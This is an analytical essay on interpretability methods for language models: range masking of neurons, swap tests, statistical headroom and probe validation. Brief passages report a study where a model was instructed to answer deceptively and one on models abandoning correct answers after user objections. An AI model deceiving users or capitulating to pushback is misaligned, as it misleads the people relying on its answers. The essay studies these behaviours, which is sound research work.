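The 26 activations that escape masking do so because their values are atypical of sports, which also makes them unusually informative. On average, they lie nearly three standard deviations from the sports mean, compared with one for business activations in general. Range masking therefore preserves the parts of a business headline's representation that differ most from sports, which helps later layers avoid the answer "sports".

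The test that varied the range's width in GPT-2 fits this account. The mask was already affecting the other news topics while accuracy on them stayed almost level, up to a $\tau$ of 2.4. The model's average confidence in those topics fell from 93.6% at a $\tau$ of 0.3 to 88.5% at 2.4, and it reached 85.8% at 4.5. About two thirds of the loss in confidence occurred before accuracy on those topics began to fall noticeably.

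### Masking every neuron

Haider and colleagues also varied the share of GPT-2's neurons that they masked. Accuracy on the target concept fell by similar amounts under whole-neuron masking and range masking. Accuracy on the other concepts dropped steeply once whole-neuron masking covered more than half of the neurons, but it stayed stable under range masking up to 100%. They attribute this difference to the greater precision of ranges, which matters more as the mask includes more polysemantic neurons.

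However, at 100% the experiment includes every neuron, even the lowest-ranked ones, whose distributions overlap most according to the researchers. If selectivity depended on finding neurons with a separate range for the concept, adding hundreds of neurons that lack such a range should have weakened the selectivity.

The trigger rates offer a simpler explanation. Whole-neuron masking at 100% sets the entire vector to zero on every input, so the vector keeps no information about the topic. Range masking sets about 758 of the 768 activations to zero on a target input, but fewer on any input that differs from the target. One would expect this curve if the mask acted as a detector built from the whole vector.

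The comparison with steering in Llama suggests the same thing. The researchers masked each neuron's activations within one standard deviation of its target mean, and accuracy still fell much further on the target topic than on the others. Under the same normal assumptions, this range has a trigger rate of 68% on the target and 48% on a concept whose mean is one standard deviation away. That modest difference could separate the topics well when repeated across thousands of neurons.

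### How much do the ranges overlap?

Haider and colleagues say that highly ranked neurons have distinct distributions for different concepts, with limited overlap. Their overlap measurements support this for some models and datasets but not for others. The table gives the share of comparisons between pairs of concepts that fall in the lowest and highest of four overlap bands.

| Model and dataset | Overlap below 25% | Overlap above 75% |
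|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| BERT, Emotions | 56.1% | 11.8% |
| BERT, AG-News | 52.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 22.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Llama, AG-News | 17.9% | 28.1% |

"Limited overlap" is accurate for BERT on DBPedia-14 but wrong for Llama on Emotions, where high overlap is more than nine times as common as low overlap. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations that the distributions still partly overlap and that their method cannot fully separate the concepts.

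These bands can be converted into approximate trigger rates if overlap means the area shared by two normal curves of equal spread. An overlap of 75% then puts the curves' means 0.64 standard deviations apart and gives a trigger rate of 97%, while an overlap of 50% gives 87%. So for Llama on Emotions, the mask would overwrite at least 97% of the other emotion's activations in 42% of the comparisons, and at least 87% in 76% of them. These rates are only a guide, because the researchers derived their overlap figures from AUC and may have used a different definition.

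When all three datasets are combined, 43% of Llama's comparisons fall in the lowest band. No single dataset has more than 27% there, so the combined figure cannot be an average of the three. The combined analysis probably also compared concepts from different datasets, such as an emotion with a news topic. The datasets' texts and prompts differ in many ways, so their activations could be easy to separate for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

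The ranges are most clearly separated in BERT on DBPedia-14. Range masking there lowered the model's confidence by 77 points but barely lowered its accuracy on the target category. Masking well-separated ranges therefore does not necessarily change the model's answer.

### What zero puts in place of the original value

Setting an activation to zero may do more than remove a concept, because zero may be a typical value for another concept. Consider a classifier with a single neuron $e$ that gives each topic a score and picks the highest:

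$$\text{world: } 0, \qquad \text{business: } e - 1.5, \qquad \text{sports: } 2e - 5.$$

The network answers "world" when $e$ is below 1.5, "business" between 1.5 and 3.5, and "sports" above 3.5. Suppose the neuron's activations average 1 on world headlines, 2.5 on business headlines and 5 on sports headlines, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. In this network, the ranges carry the concepts.

Range masking with zero is misleading here. Masking the business or sports range makes the network label headlines on that topic as world news, since zero is on the "world" side of the boundary. Masking the world range replaces values near 1 with zero, but the network still answers "world". Accuracy on world news therefore doesn't fall, although the network relies on $e$ to recognise world news as much as it does for the other topics.

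It therefore helps to record which wrong answers a masked model gives. If the model has only lost information about business news, its errors might be spread across several topics. If nearly all of its errors are "world", the replacement value may have pushed it toward that answer, although a model without the information may also default to one answer.

GPT-2's results on film reviews show that accuracy by class can mislead. When range masking targeted one of the two labels, the model gave the same answer to almost every review. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 6% on the target label and rose from 94% to 99.5% on the other, for an average of 53%, close to the chance level of 50%. Yet selectivity, the drop on the target minus the drop on the other label, was 96 points. By that measure, a nearly complete loss of information about sentiment would look like the precise removal of one label. Whole-neuron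 masking produced almost the same pattern. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper's summary table gives an average fall on the target of only about 20 points for GPT-2 on these reviews.

Haider and colleagues recognise that zeroing distorts activations, but argue that range masking limits the distortion by zeroing only a narrow slice of each neuron's values. This is true on text unrelated to the target, but on the target's own inputs the slice contains almost every value the neuron takes, so the distortion is about as large as under whole-neuron masking.

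### Neurons that signal an absence

A high activation can also mean that something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this in image classifiers. They say that neuron $j$ encodes the absence of a concept $C$ if adding the concept to an input $x$ lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0]).$$

For example, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of snouts typical of other breeds. A neuron can detect this absence if it has a negative connection to a detector for those snouts and another source of activation that keeps it on when they are absent.

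Hesse and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network they built by hand to detect movement from left to right. Movement in the opposite direction suppressed one of its outputs. Standard methods, which look for whatever activates a neuron, did not reveal this suppression, but searching for the inputs that lowered the activation most did reveal it.

Range masking could miss a neuron that signals a concept with a low value, or give a misleading result about it. Suppose a neuron in the news classifier is near 0 on sports headlines and near 4 on all others, and later layers use a low value as evidence of sports. A ranking by mean absolute activation would put this neuron at the bottom for sports. Even if it were selected, zeroing values already near 0 would change little, so the test would miss the model's reliance on it.

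Masking the neuron's business range would replace values near 4 with a value typical of sports, so the network might label business headlines as sports. Accuracy on business headlines would then drop, even though a value near 4 indicates only that a headline isn't about sports. Testing world and science headlines would show this, because the neuron has the same value for them and accuracy on them would drop equally.

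### Intervening next to the output

The layer also affects what a selective drop can show. A neuron close to the output may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than the property of the text that led to it. In that case, overwriting the neuron tests how the model reads out its answer and gives little evidence of how the model reached it.

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on strings that mix several kinds of brackets, each of which must balance separately. The models have to predict which symbols may come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same kind is still open, so it helps to track how many are open, which is called the stack depth.

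Singh trained a linear probe to read the stack depth from the final hidden state $h$, took the main direction $w$ of the probe's weights, and removed a growing share $\alpha$ of the state's component along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha (w \cdot h)\, w.$$

The share of strings on which the model got every position right fell to almost zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

But Singh passed the edited state only to the decoder, a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, and did not rerun any of the transformer's own computation. The experiment shows that the decoder uses this direction. It is much weaker evidence about whether the transformer computes its answer with something like a stack, because any network that solves the task must give its decoder information about which brackets are still open, whatever method it uses to compute that information. Singh notes that the test isolates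 the decoder's predictions and leaves interventions in the middle of the network to future work.

The NeuronLens experiments have a milder form of this limitation, since they intervene in a late layer where the model predicts the label. Llama's ranges also come only from texts it classified correctly, so the values typical of sports headlines are the same as those typical of being about to answer "sports". The tests on pronouns and punctuation cannot separate the concept from the predicted answer at all, because the concept is the next word or symbol.

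Misclassified headlines could help show whether the range follows the topic or the model's answer. If the model labels a business headline as sports and its activations fall in the sports range, the range follows the answer. Researchers could also mask the same sports ranges during a different task that depends on the topic, such as choosing a suitable next sentence. This should hurt performance if the ranges represent sports news, but not if the neurons only promote the label "sports".

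Masking whole neurons also worked almost as well as masking ranges on Emotions in GPT-2's last layer, where removal was most selective. Nearly all of the selectivity there therefore came from the choice of neurons and layer.

### What the drop still shows

These objections matter less if the aim is to erase a concept. Someone who wants a model to stop recognising one category may not care whether the mask removes a representation or detects the category and disrupts the model, because a selective effect is useful either way. But the mask still needs to work on new inputs, and one based on short news headlines might miss sports news in a long interview.

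A drop also shows that the overwritten values mattered on the inputs where the mask acted. In the toy network, the output depended on $c$ having a value near 10. A drop is informative because a mask can overwrite many activations without changing the answer, as it did in BERT on DBPedia-14. But a drop does not show whether the network uses the *difference* between the target's values and those of other concepts.

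Constants like $c$ may not fully explain the results in Llama. Replacing a pure constant with its mean should do little harm, yet replacing activations within the range with the neuron's mean still removed nearly all accuracy on the target DBPedia-14 category. This is some evidence that the neurons carry something specific to the category. But the researchers computed the means on Wikipedia text, and the neurons may have quite different averages at the position where Llama predicts a label, so the replacement itself could have been disruptive.

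Different activation levels could also plausibly have different effects. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) measured the score of the correct word while varying the strength of interventions on single neurons and pairs of neurons in the attention heads of three language models. The effects were nonlinear and differed between neurons. A neuron's effect can therefore depend on its activation level, but this doesn't show that the levels match the ranges of particular concepts.

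Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs that cause a neuron's lower activations are often very different from those that cause its highest ones. This fits the idea of ranges, but they conclude that a neuron is better understood as a linear combination of concepts. The two views lead to different predictions for texts with more than one concept. Suppose sports adds 2 to a neuron's activation and business adds 5. A headline about a football club's stock market listing would then give 7, which may lie outside both concepts' ranges. Datasets that give each text a single label rarely test this.

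### Tests that could tell the difference

Shuffling the labels is a natural control, but it is too easy to pass on its own. Researchers would assign the topic labels to headlines at random, compute ranges from the random groups, and repeat the masking. Each random group contains every topic, so its range is centred on the overall mean and covers almost all activations. With two equally common concepts whose means are two standard deviations apart, a shuffled range would have a trigger rate of 99.4% on both. Masking that range would be like masking the whole neuron, so the real range would look more selective simply because its labels contain information.

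A harder version would use a property that can be read from the activations but that the task doesn't require. For example, some AG-News texts name the news agency Reuters. If masking the ranges for "mentions Reuters" lowered topic accuracy mainly on texts that mention Reuters, that would show that a selective drop can occur even when the model doesn't use the concept that defines the range.

Another control masks random neurons at the same times as the original mask. It pairs each selected neuron with a random one and overwrites the random neuron whenever the selected neuron's activation falls in the masked range, so both masks trigger equally often on every topic. If the damage is just as selective, the selectivity comes from when the mask acts rather than from what it overwrites. The replacements should also change the random neurons by about as much as the original mask changes the selected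 ones, since the selected neurons tend to have unusually large activations.

Interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs, test the meaning of a range more directly. The researcher would replace the selected neurons' values on one headline (the base) with their values on another (the source). If the base is a sports headline, the model's answer should stay the same when the source is also about sports and change to "business" when the source is about business. The two toy neurons both produce selective drops under range masking, but they give different results on this test.

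| Intervention | Neuron $c$ (a constant that varies slightly) | Neuron $e$ (ranges carry the topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero within the target's range | Sports fails, other topics unharmed | Business fails, other topics unharmed |
| Swap within a concept | No change | Almost never a change |
| Swap across concepts | No change | Answer changes to the source's topic |

*Causal Scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations within a concept. The researcher states what each component computes, and the method replaces the component's activation with one from a random input on which that computation gives the same result. It does this throughout the network at once, and replaces the activations of components the researcher considers unimportant with those from any random input. If the explanation is right, the network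 should perform about as well as before. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example: if a component only detects whether a number is even, its activation from another even number should work just as well.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. One hypothesis was that a particular attention head checks whether a closing parenthesis ever comes before its partner. If so, the head's output should be interchangeable between any two strings that give the same result on this check, even if they differ in everything else.

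The claim under test is usually that a component carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network could do without the component. The method tests this directly by replacing the component's activation with a real one from another input, which breaks only the component's link to the current input.

A standard score for swaps across concepts is interchange intervention accuracy. *PLOT* (2026) defines it as the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the simpler causal model's prediction. For the news classifier, that prediction is the source headline's topic. This test is stricter than checking for a drop in accuracy because the model has to give a particular new answer, which random damage would rarely produce.

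The test needs swaps both within a concept and across concepts. If the network ignores a neuron, swapping its value never changes the output, so the neuron passes every within-concept swap. Swapping an entire late-layer vector across concepts will probably transfer the answer too, whichever neurons matter. To test ranges, researchers would swap only the selected neurons and compare the result with swapping random groups of the same size.

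Even if the range passed the swap tests, other explanations would remain possible. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) shows that neither causal scrubbing nor interchange intervention accuracy can always distinguish two explanations with the same input-output behaviour but different internal steps. For a neuron near the output, "this neuron represents business news" and "this neuron promotes the answer 'business'" predict the same result for every swap between correctly classified headlines. Swaps therefore have to be combined with tests on earlier layers or other tasks.

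Haider and colleagues did not run any of these tests. Their comparison of ranking methods shows that the choice of neurons matters under whole-neuron masking, but it does not include random neurons or match trigger rates. Their closest experiment to a swap across concepts steered only activations inside the target's range, and accuracy on the target fell by 90 to 100 points. But they shifted the activations towards an average of several topics rather than a particular one, and they report only how often the model lost the correct label, not which label it gave instead.

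## Why must the unmodified model show a real signal first?

Masks and swaps are informative only if the model can already do the task. Suppose a news classifier assigns headlines to four topics at random, and a researcher masks the neurons thought to represent sports news. Accuracy will stay at 25% whether those neurons carry nothing about sports or carry a clear signal that later layers cannot turn into an answer. The unchanged score therefore doesn't show whether the model relies on these neurons.

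### Headroom

Headroom is the distance a score can fall before it reaches chance:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{baseline accuracy} - \text{chance level}.$$

This is the largest drop that losing information can cause by itself. Accuracy can fall further only if the intervention pushes the model towards wrong answers, as counterfactual replacement values do.

How far masking can lower accuracy before it reaches chance depends on the task. An accuracy of 54% is 4 points above chance on a task with two equally common answers and 29 points above chance on a task with four. Chance is higher when some labels are more common than others. If 60% of the headlines in a two-way test are about sports, a classifier that always answers "sports" scores 60%, so a baseline of 62% can fall only 2 points before it reaches chance.

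Scoring well below chance, unlike scoring at chance, requires information about the answer. Tiwari and colleagues instructed a language model to answer deceptively, and it got 40.3% of true-or-false statements right. After they removed features that influenced its answers, it got 33.0% right, even further from the 50% expected from guessing. An intervention on such a model can visibly raise or lower its score.

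### How many items a test needs

Small headroom makes a test expensive. The experiment has two arms, the unmodified model and the masked one, with accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items each arm needs:

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma_D^2}{(p_A - p_B)^2},$$

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1 - p_A) + p_B(1 - p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1 - p_A)\,p_B(1 - p_B)}.$$

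The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the two arms tend to get the same items right. It is 0 if the arms are independent, for example when each gets its own random sample of items.

Suppose the mask destroys the skill completely, so that accuracy on a two-way task falls to 50%. With independent arms and a baseline of 54%, the test needs

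$$N = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2484 + 0.25)}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}445$$

items per arm. With a baseline of 90%, it needs

$$N = \frac{7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.25)}{0.40^2} \approx 17.$$

| Baseline | Chance level | Headroom | Items per arm to detect a complete loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 50% | 4 points | 2,445 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 70% | 50% | 20 points | 91 |
| 90% | 50% | 40 points | 17 |
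| 54% | 25% | 29 points | 41 |

These are the easiest cases because they assume the mask removes the skill entirely. If it removed only half of the 54% model's advantage over guessing, each arm would need about 9,800 items.

Before masking anything, the researcher also has to establish that the baseline is above chance. On 200 items, a score of 54% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the model could easily be guessing. Distinguishing a true accuracy of 54% from 50% with the same power takes about 1,220 items.

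### Running both arms on the same items

Researchers normally give both versions of the model the same items, which can reduce the number of items they need. The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items, those that one version answers correctly and the other doesn't. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that items both versions get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which version is better.

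If $p_{disc}$ is the share of discordant items, the variance in Kotawala's formula becomes

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_{disc} - (p_A - p_B)^2.$$

For a drop from 54% to 50%, the number of items then depends on how many answers the mask changes along the way.

| Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 4% (every change is from right to wrong) | 189 |
| 10% | 483 |
| 20% | 974 |
| 50% (the masked model guesses afresh) | 2,445 |

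Pairing helps most when the masked model keeps nearly all of its old answers, including its lucky guesses. If it guesses afresh on every item, half of the items are discordant, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed. At a baseline of 90%, pairing makes little difference, because at best it reduces the number needed from 17 to 12.

Pairing usually helps in practice. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that it reduced the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15. Those pairs were of different models, whereas a masked model is an altered copy of the original. Compressed models are also altered copies, so they are a closer comparison. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. With pairing, showing that the two were within 2 points of each other took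 about a quarter as many items.

In the same data, the number of items needed depends on how many answers change rather than on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a difficult science test, needed 749 items at the typical rate of disagreement, while the easier MMLU needed 2,164. Accuracy alone can hide these changes. In 145 comparisons the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of them it got different items right.

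A smaller test may be unable to detect even a complete loss. With $n$ items, the smallest difference that a paired test detects 80% of the time is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{p_{disc}/n}.$$

With 200 items, of which 12% are discordant (answered correctly by only one of the two versions of the model), the smallest drop the test can reliably detect is 6.9 points. A model that starts at 54% on a two-way task can drop only 4 points before it reaches chance.

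The sample-size calculation and the choice of test can also make a sample less adequate than it looks. Kotawala warns against taking the number of items from a calculator for independent arms and multiplying it by $1 - \rho$, because with several common tools this gives about half the correct number. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 items instead of 1,028. The choice of test matters when the sample is small. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version had considerably less power than the ordinary version or a variant called the mid-p test.

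If the model samples its answers at random, researchers can also ask each question several times. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers this design. Repeating questions averages out the randomness of individual answers, but not the luck of which questions the test contains.

### Floors and ceilings

In the arithmetic task in Huang's study, GPT-2 small had to add two numbers between 1 and 20, and it got none of 200 sums right. In the copying task, it read four unrelated words followed by the first three again and had to supply the fourth, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time.

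Accuracy on the sums could not fall any further, so no mask could have shown an effect on it. Accuracy on copying had plenty of room to fall, but it could miss moderate damage. The correct word's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads reduced that to about 29%. A word with a probability of 29% can still be the model's top choice, in which case accuracy doesn't change. Huang therefore used log-probability to select and test the heads.

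Log-probability also has a ceiling of 0. If a mask lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability falls by only 0.009 nats, but the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by 2.3. Unlike the models in Kadir and colleagues' tests on network addresses, GPT-2 small was right without being confident on the copying task, so its log-probability had room to change.

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) uses log-odds for this reason. It studies how audio-language models judge from speech whether someone is cognitively impaired. A mask counted as having an effect only if it changed both the average probability and the log-odds more than random masks did.

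Log-probability or log-odds can also reveal a signal in a model whose accuracy is at chance. Suppose a model gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0.6 when it is singular. It always answers "plural", so it scores 50% on a balanced test, but its log-odds for "plural" differ by 1.8 between the two cases. If masking a neuron removed that difference, the result would show that the model's probabilities relied on the neuron, even though its accuracy did not change.

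The arithmetic result in GPT-2 small is harder to interpret. The average log-probability of the correct sum was −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700. Assigning equal probability to every possible sum from 2 to 40 would score −3.66. GPT-2 small did much worse, which suggests that it often assigned little total probability to numbers in this range.

Yet the reported difference between the two tasks implies that when Huang removed one of the five copying heads, the log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27 nats on average. This drop can't show that the heads do addition, because the model gets no sums right. The heads may have made the model slightly more likely to write a number after an equals sign, which would raise the probability of both right and wrong sums.

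When the model's performance is at the floor, log-probability can therefore show that a component affects how likely the model is to produce a particular piece of text, but not that the component supports a skill the model lacks. A better measure would be the difference between the log-probability of "17" and the average log-probability of wrong sums of the same form. If that difference is zero before masking, the model has no measurable knowledge of the answer for masking to remove, however much the log-probability of "17" changes.

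A baseline can also be low because of how the answers are scored. In a small experiment on a single unmodified model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text. A low baseline is therefore a reason to read some of the model's answers before concluding that it can't do the task.

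### Validating the representation

Besides a high baseline, the test needs a candidate representation that shows a real signal before the intervention. The baseline shows only that the model has a skill. If the chosen neurons or direction don't track the concept, masking them doesn't test whether the model relies on it.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, included this check in a study of models that abandon correct answers. A model answered a factual question, the user objected, and the model replied again. The researchers counted the reply as a flip if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and as a hold if it kept the correct answer. They tested eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a pool of 568 questions. They pre-registered their hypotheses and thresholds, meaning they fixed them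 before collecting data.

For each model, they looked for a direction in the hidden state that distinguished flips from holds. They used only questions that had produced both outcomes under different objections. For each question, they took the difference between the average activations for flips and for holds, then averaged these differences across questions. This keeps the direction from simply separating hard questions from easy ones. To score the direction, they left out one question at a time, recomputed the direction from the others, and tested it on the one left out.

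The direction then had to pass a validation gate with two conditions:

- Its AUC for telling flips from holds had to be at least 0.70.
- Its AUC had to exceed a threshold from shuffled labels, set at the mean plus two standard deviations of 20 shuffles within questions.

Beating the shuffled labels shows that the direction carries some information, and reaching an AUC of 0.70 shows that it carries a useful amount. Seven of the eight models beat the shuffled labels, but only the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 0.70.

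The researchers also ran a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works. They used the same procedure to look for a direction separating conversations with an objection from those without one, and it scored 1.000 in all eight models. They conclude that a failure at the gate means the direction is absent, not that the method is broken. But the control is much easier than the real task, because the two kinds of conversation contain visibly different text. The procedure could still miss a faint direction when it has only the 17 to 84 usable questions each model provided.

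Next, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction from the hidden state at every layer in three models and counted flips on new questions. The table gives the change in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | AUC | Gate | Flip rate before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | fail | 24.0% | −2.1 [−5.9, +2.1] |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | marginal pass | 21.2% | +1.4 [−2.0, +4.8] |
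| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | pass | 17.8% | −4.8 [−8.3, −1.2] |

In Qwen-7B, the ablation removed about a quarter of the flips. The other two intervals include zero. The researchers conclude that probe quality, rather than statistical significance, predicts whether a direction matters causally.

Three models give this conclusion only weak support. The estimates don't follow the order of the AUCs, since the direction that failed the gate had a larger effect of the expected sign than the one that narrowly passed. The intervals also overlap, and the one for Qwen-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the failed direction could still matter as much as the successful one. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7 if we treat them as independent.

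The contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is stronger, because Llama's interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points. But these models differ in more than probe quality. The researchers' intervention software made Llama-8B fall into repetition loops in 13% of conversations, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in their ordinary software. The comparison between the arms is still fair because both used the same software, but the baseline was a less coherent version of the model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also passed the gate, with an AUC of 0.720, and would have provided a fourth case, but the researchers postponed its ablation because of a spending limit.

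Evidence from other models is mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech recognisers' errors for some groups of speakers. They added a direction for an attribute such as age to one layer at a time and checked whether layers with better probes gave larger improvements. The rank correlation was 0.64 for age in HuBERT but only 0.004 for sex or gender in Whisper.

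A more accurate probe can be a worse guide to intervention. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes that read a network's estimate of a hidden state. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the estimate almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the probe's directions had practically no effect on the output. A probe with a penalty on large weights had more than ten times the error, but interventions based on it mostly changed the output as predicted.

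A gate can therefore reject poor candidates, but passing it doesn't show that the model uses the direction, or even that the direction represents the intended concept. In the pushback study, each question appeared only once with each type of objection, such as an appeal to an expert or an expression of disappointment. A flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types of objection, so the direction could partly reflect the objections' wording. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by computing a separate direction for each type of objection. These directions all pointed broadly the same way, which makes wording unlikely to be the whole explanation.

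It also helps to check that the intervention removed its target. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe regained the original accuracy in every case. Without this check, a researcher could mistake an incomplete deletion for evidence about what the model needs.

### Keeping only correctly answered items

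Discarding every item the model gets wrong raises the baseline to 100% by construction, so any disturbance that changes an answer can only lower the score.

A model that guesses on a two-way task gets about half of the items right. If a researcher keeps only those items, accuracy starts at 100%, and any intervention that makes the model guess again will reduce it to about 50%. This drop is not evidence that the intervention removed a real signal, because the model was guessing from the start.

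The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the model has some real knowledge. If a model knows some answers, guesses the rest and scores 54%, it knows 8% of the answers, and about 85% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. An intervention that leaves its knowledge intact but makes it guess afresh would lower its score on the selected items from 100% to 57%, while its score on all items would stay at 54%. If the model scores 90%, only 11% of its correct answers are guesses, and the same intervention would lower its score on the selected items to 94%. Selection therefore distorts the score most when the original headroom is small, which is when researchers have the most reason to use it.

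Real data from compressed models show how large this effect can be. Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on the same mathematics problems. The GPTQ version scored 74.3% and the AWQ version 73.7%, a difference of 0.6 points. But 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version, and 8.5% only by the AWQ version. If we kept only the problems that one version solved, the other would seem 12 points worse, whichever version we chose.

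Even a trivial disturbance can change a model's answers. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one of their models at lower numerical precision, more than 10% of the labels for its conversations changed.

Haider and colleagues selected Llama's texts in this way, so its baseline was 100% for every class of AG-News and DBPedia-14. In the main Emotions experiment, however, the baseline averaged 81.5%, and they don't explain why. On the selected DBPedia-14 texts, Llama gave the correct category an average probability of only 53%, so some of its correct answers may have been easy to overturn.

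Selection can't explain the largest drops. Masking reduced Llama's accuracy on the target news topic to about 7%, while random guessing would still score about 25%. Accuracy on the other topics fell to 52% with range masking and 34% with whole-neuron masking, but some of each loss could come from answers that almost any disturbance would have changed. Selection also made it impossible for Llama's accuracy to rise. In BERT, whose test texts the researchers did not filter in this way, masking one news topic slightly raised accuracy on the others.

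Selecting items can still be justified. Aamir and Bin Adil studied whether a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, so they had to start with questions it answered correctly. Because their ablation could also change the first answer, they compared the arms only on questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This selected for correct answers that withstood the ablation, which the model may have been less likely to abandon anyway.

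The researchers can condition on both arms here because they select by the first answer and measure the second. In NeuronLens, the selection and the measurement use the same answer, so keeping only the texts that Llama classified correctly in both arms would discard every text that the mask caused Llama to misclassify, and the measured drop would always be zero.

Researchers can fix such a test by using the correctly classified texts to choose neurons and compute ranges, then measuring both arms on new texts without first checking which ones the model gets right. If they need to select texts the model classifies correctly, they can select them with one version of the prompt and run both arms with another, such as one with different worked examples. The unmodified model will then probably score below 100%, and the shortfall roughly indicates how many of the selected answers depended on the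 original prompt.

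## What does a drop in accuracy show?

If masking lowers accuracy from a high baseline, it changed something the model needed for the task. It takes further measurements to find out what that was. Suppose a mask meant to remove sports news makes the news classifier mislabel sports headlines. There are four possible explanations:

- Loss of the concept: later layers no longer receive the information that a headline is about sports.
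- General damage: the mask disrupts processing that almost any task needs, or produces activations that later layers can't handle.
- A push toward another answer: the information is still there, but the replacement values lower the score of "sports" or raise the score of "world" on every headline.
- Damage to something else stored in the same units: the neurons may also signal proper names, for example, and the classifier may need names to recognise teams.

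Several of these can happen at once. The table gives a measurement that helps to separate each pair.

| Explanations | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Lost concept or general damage | Accuracy on other topics and tasks, perplexity, and the effect of masking matched random neurons |
| Lost concept or push | Which wrong answers the model gives, and whether its "sports" score still ranks sports headlines above the rest |
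| Lost concept or damage to something else | Accuracy on inputs where the two properties come apart, such as sports headlines without names |
| General damage or push | Accuracy on world headlines, which a push toward "world" raises and general damage lowers |
| General damage or damage to something else | Accuracy on many unrelated tasks, since general damage should lower nearly all of them |
| Push or damage to something else | Accuracy on a task that needs the other property but has different answers |

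### Measuring the size of a drop

Suppose the classifier starts at 90% accuracy on every topic, with a chance level of 25%. Masking the chosen neurons lowers accuracy to 50% on sports and to 85% on the other topics. Masking the same number of random neurons in the same layer lowers accuracy on sports to 80%. There are three common ways to express the drop on sports:

$$\text{raw drop} = 0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40,$$

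$$\text{share of above-chance performance lost} = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.25} = 0.62,$$

$$\text{drop net of control} = 0.40 - (0.90 - 0.80) = 0.30.$$

The share lost lets us compare tasks with different chance levels. The same fall from 90% to 50% would be a loss of 100% on a task with two equally common answers. In the example, the loss would be 62% if the model guessed on 62% of the sports headlines and answered the rest as before. But a push could cause the same loss by making the model wrong on the 40% of headlines that it had answered correctly but with the least certainty.

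The net drop estimates how much of the damage is due to these particular neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also divides the net drop by the baseline accuracy, which gives $0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33$ here. This adjusts for a weak baseline but not for the chance level.

Subtracting the control's drop assumes that both masks do the same amount of general damage, which may not be true. Masking the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on the other topics by only 5 points. If masking the random neurons lowered it by 10 points, the random mask did more general damage, and the subtraction removes too much. Researchers should also measure the control's effect on the other topics. They need many random sets, because any one set may be unusual. Even for a single set, the 95% interval for the net drop runs from about 21 to 39 points if each accuracy comes from a separate sample of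 200 headlines.

### Accuracy below chance

The share of above-chance performance lost can exceed 100%, because accuracy can fall below chance. When Haider and colleagues masked whole neurons in GPT-2, its average accuracy on the target news topic fell from 94.5% to 7.4%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model lost 125% of its advantage over guessing. The average probability it gave to the correct topic fell from 93% to 6%, which is also below the 25% that a model with no information and no preference would give each topic.

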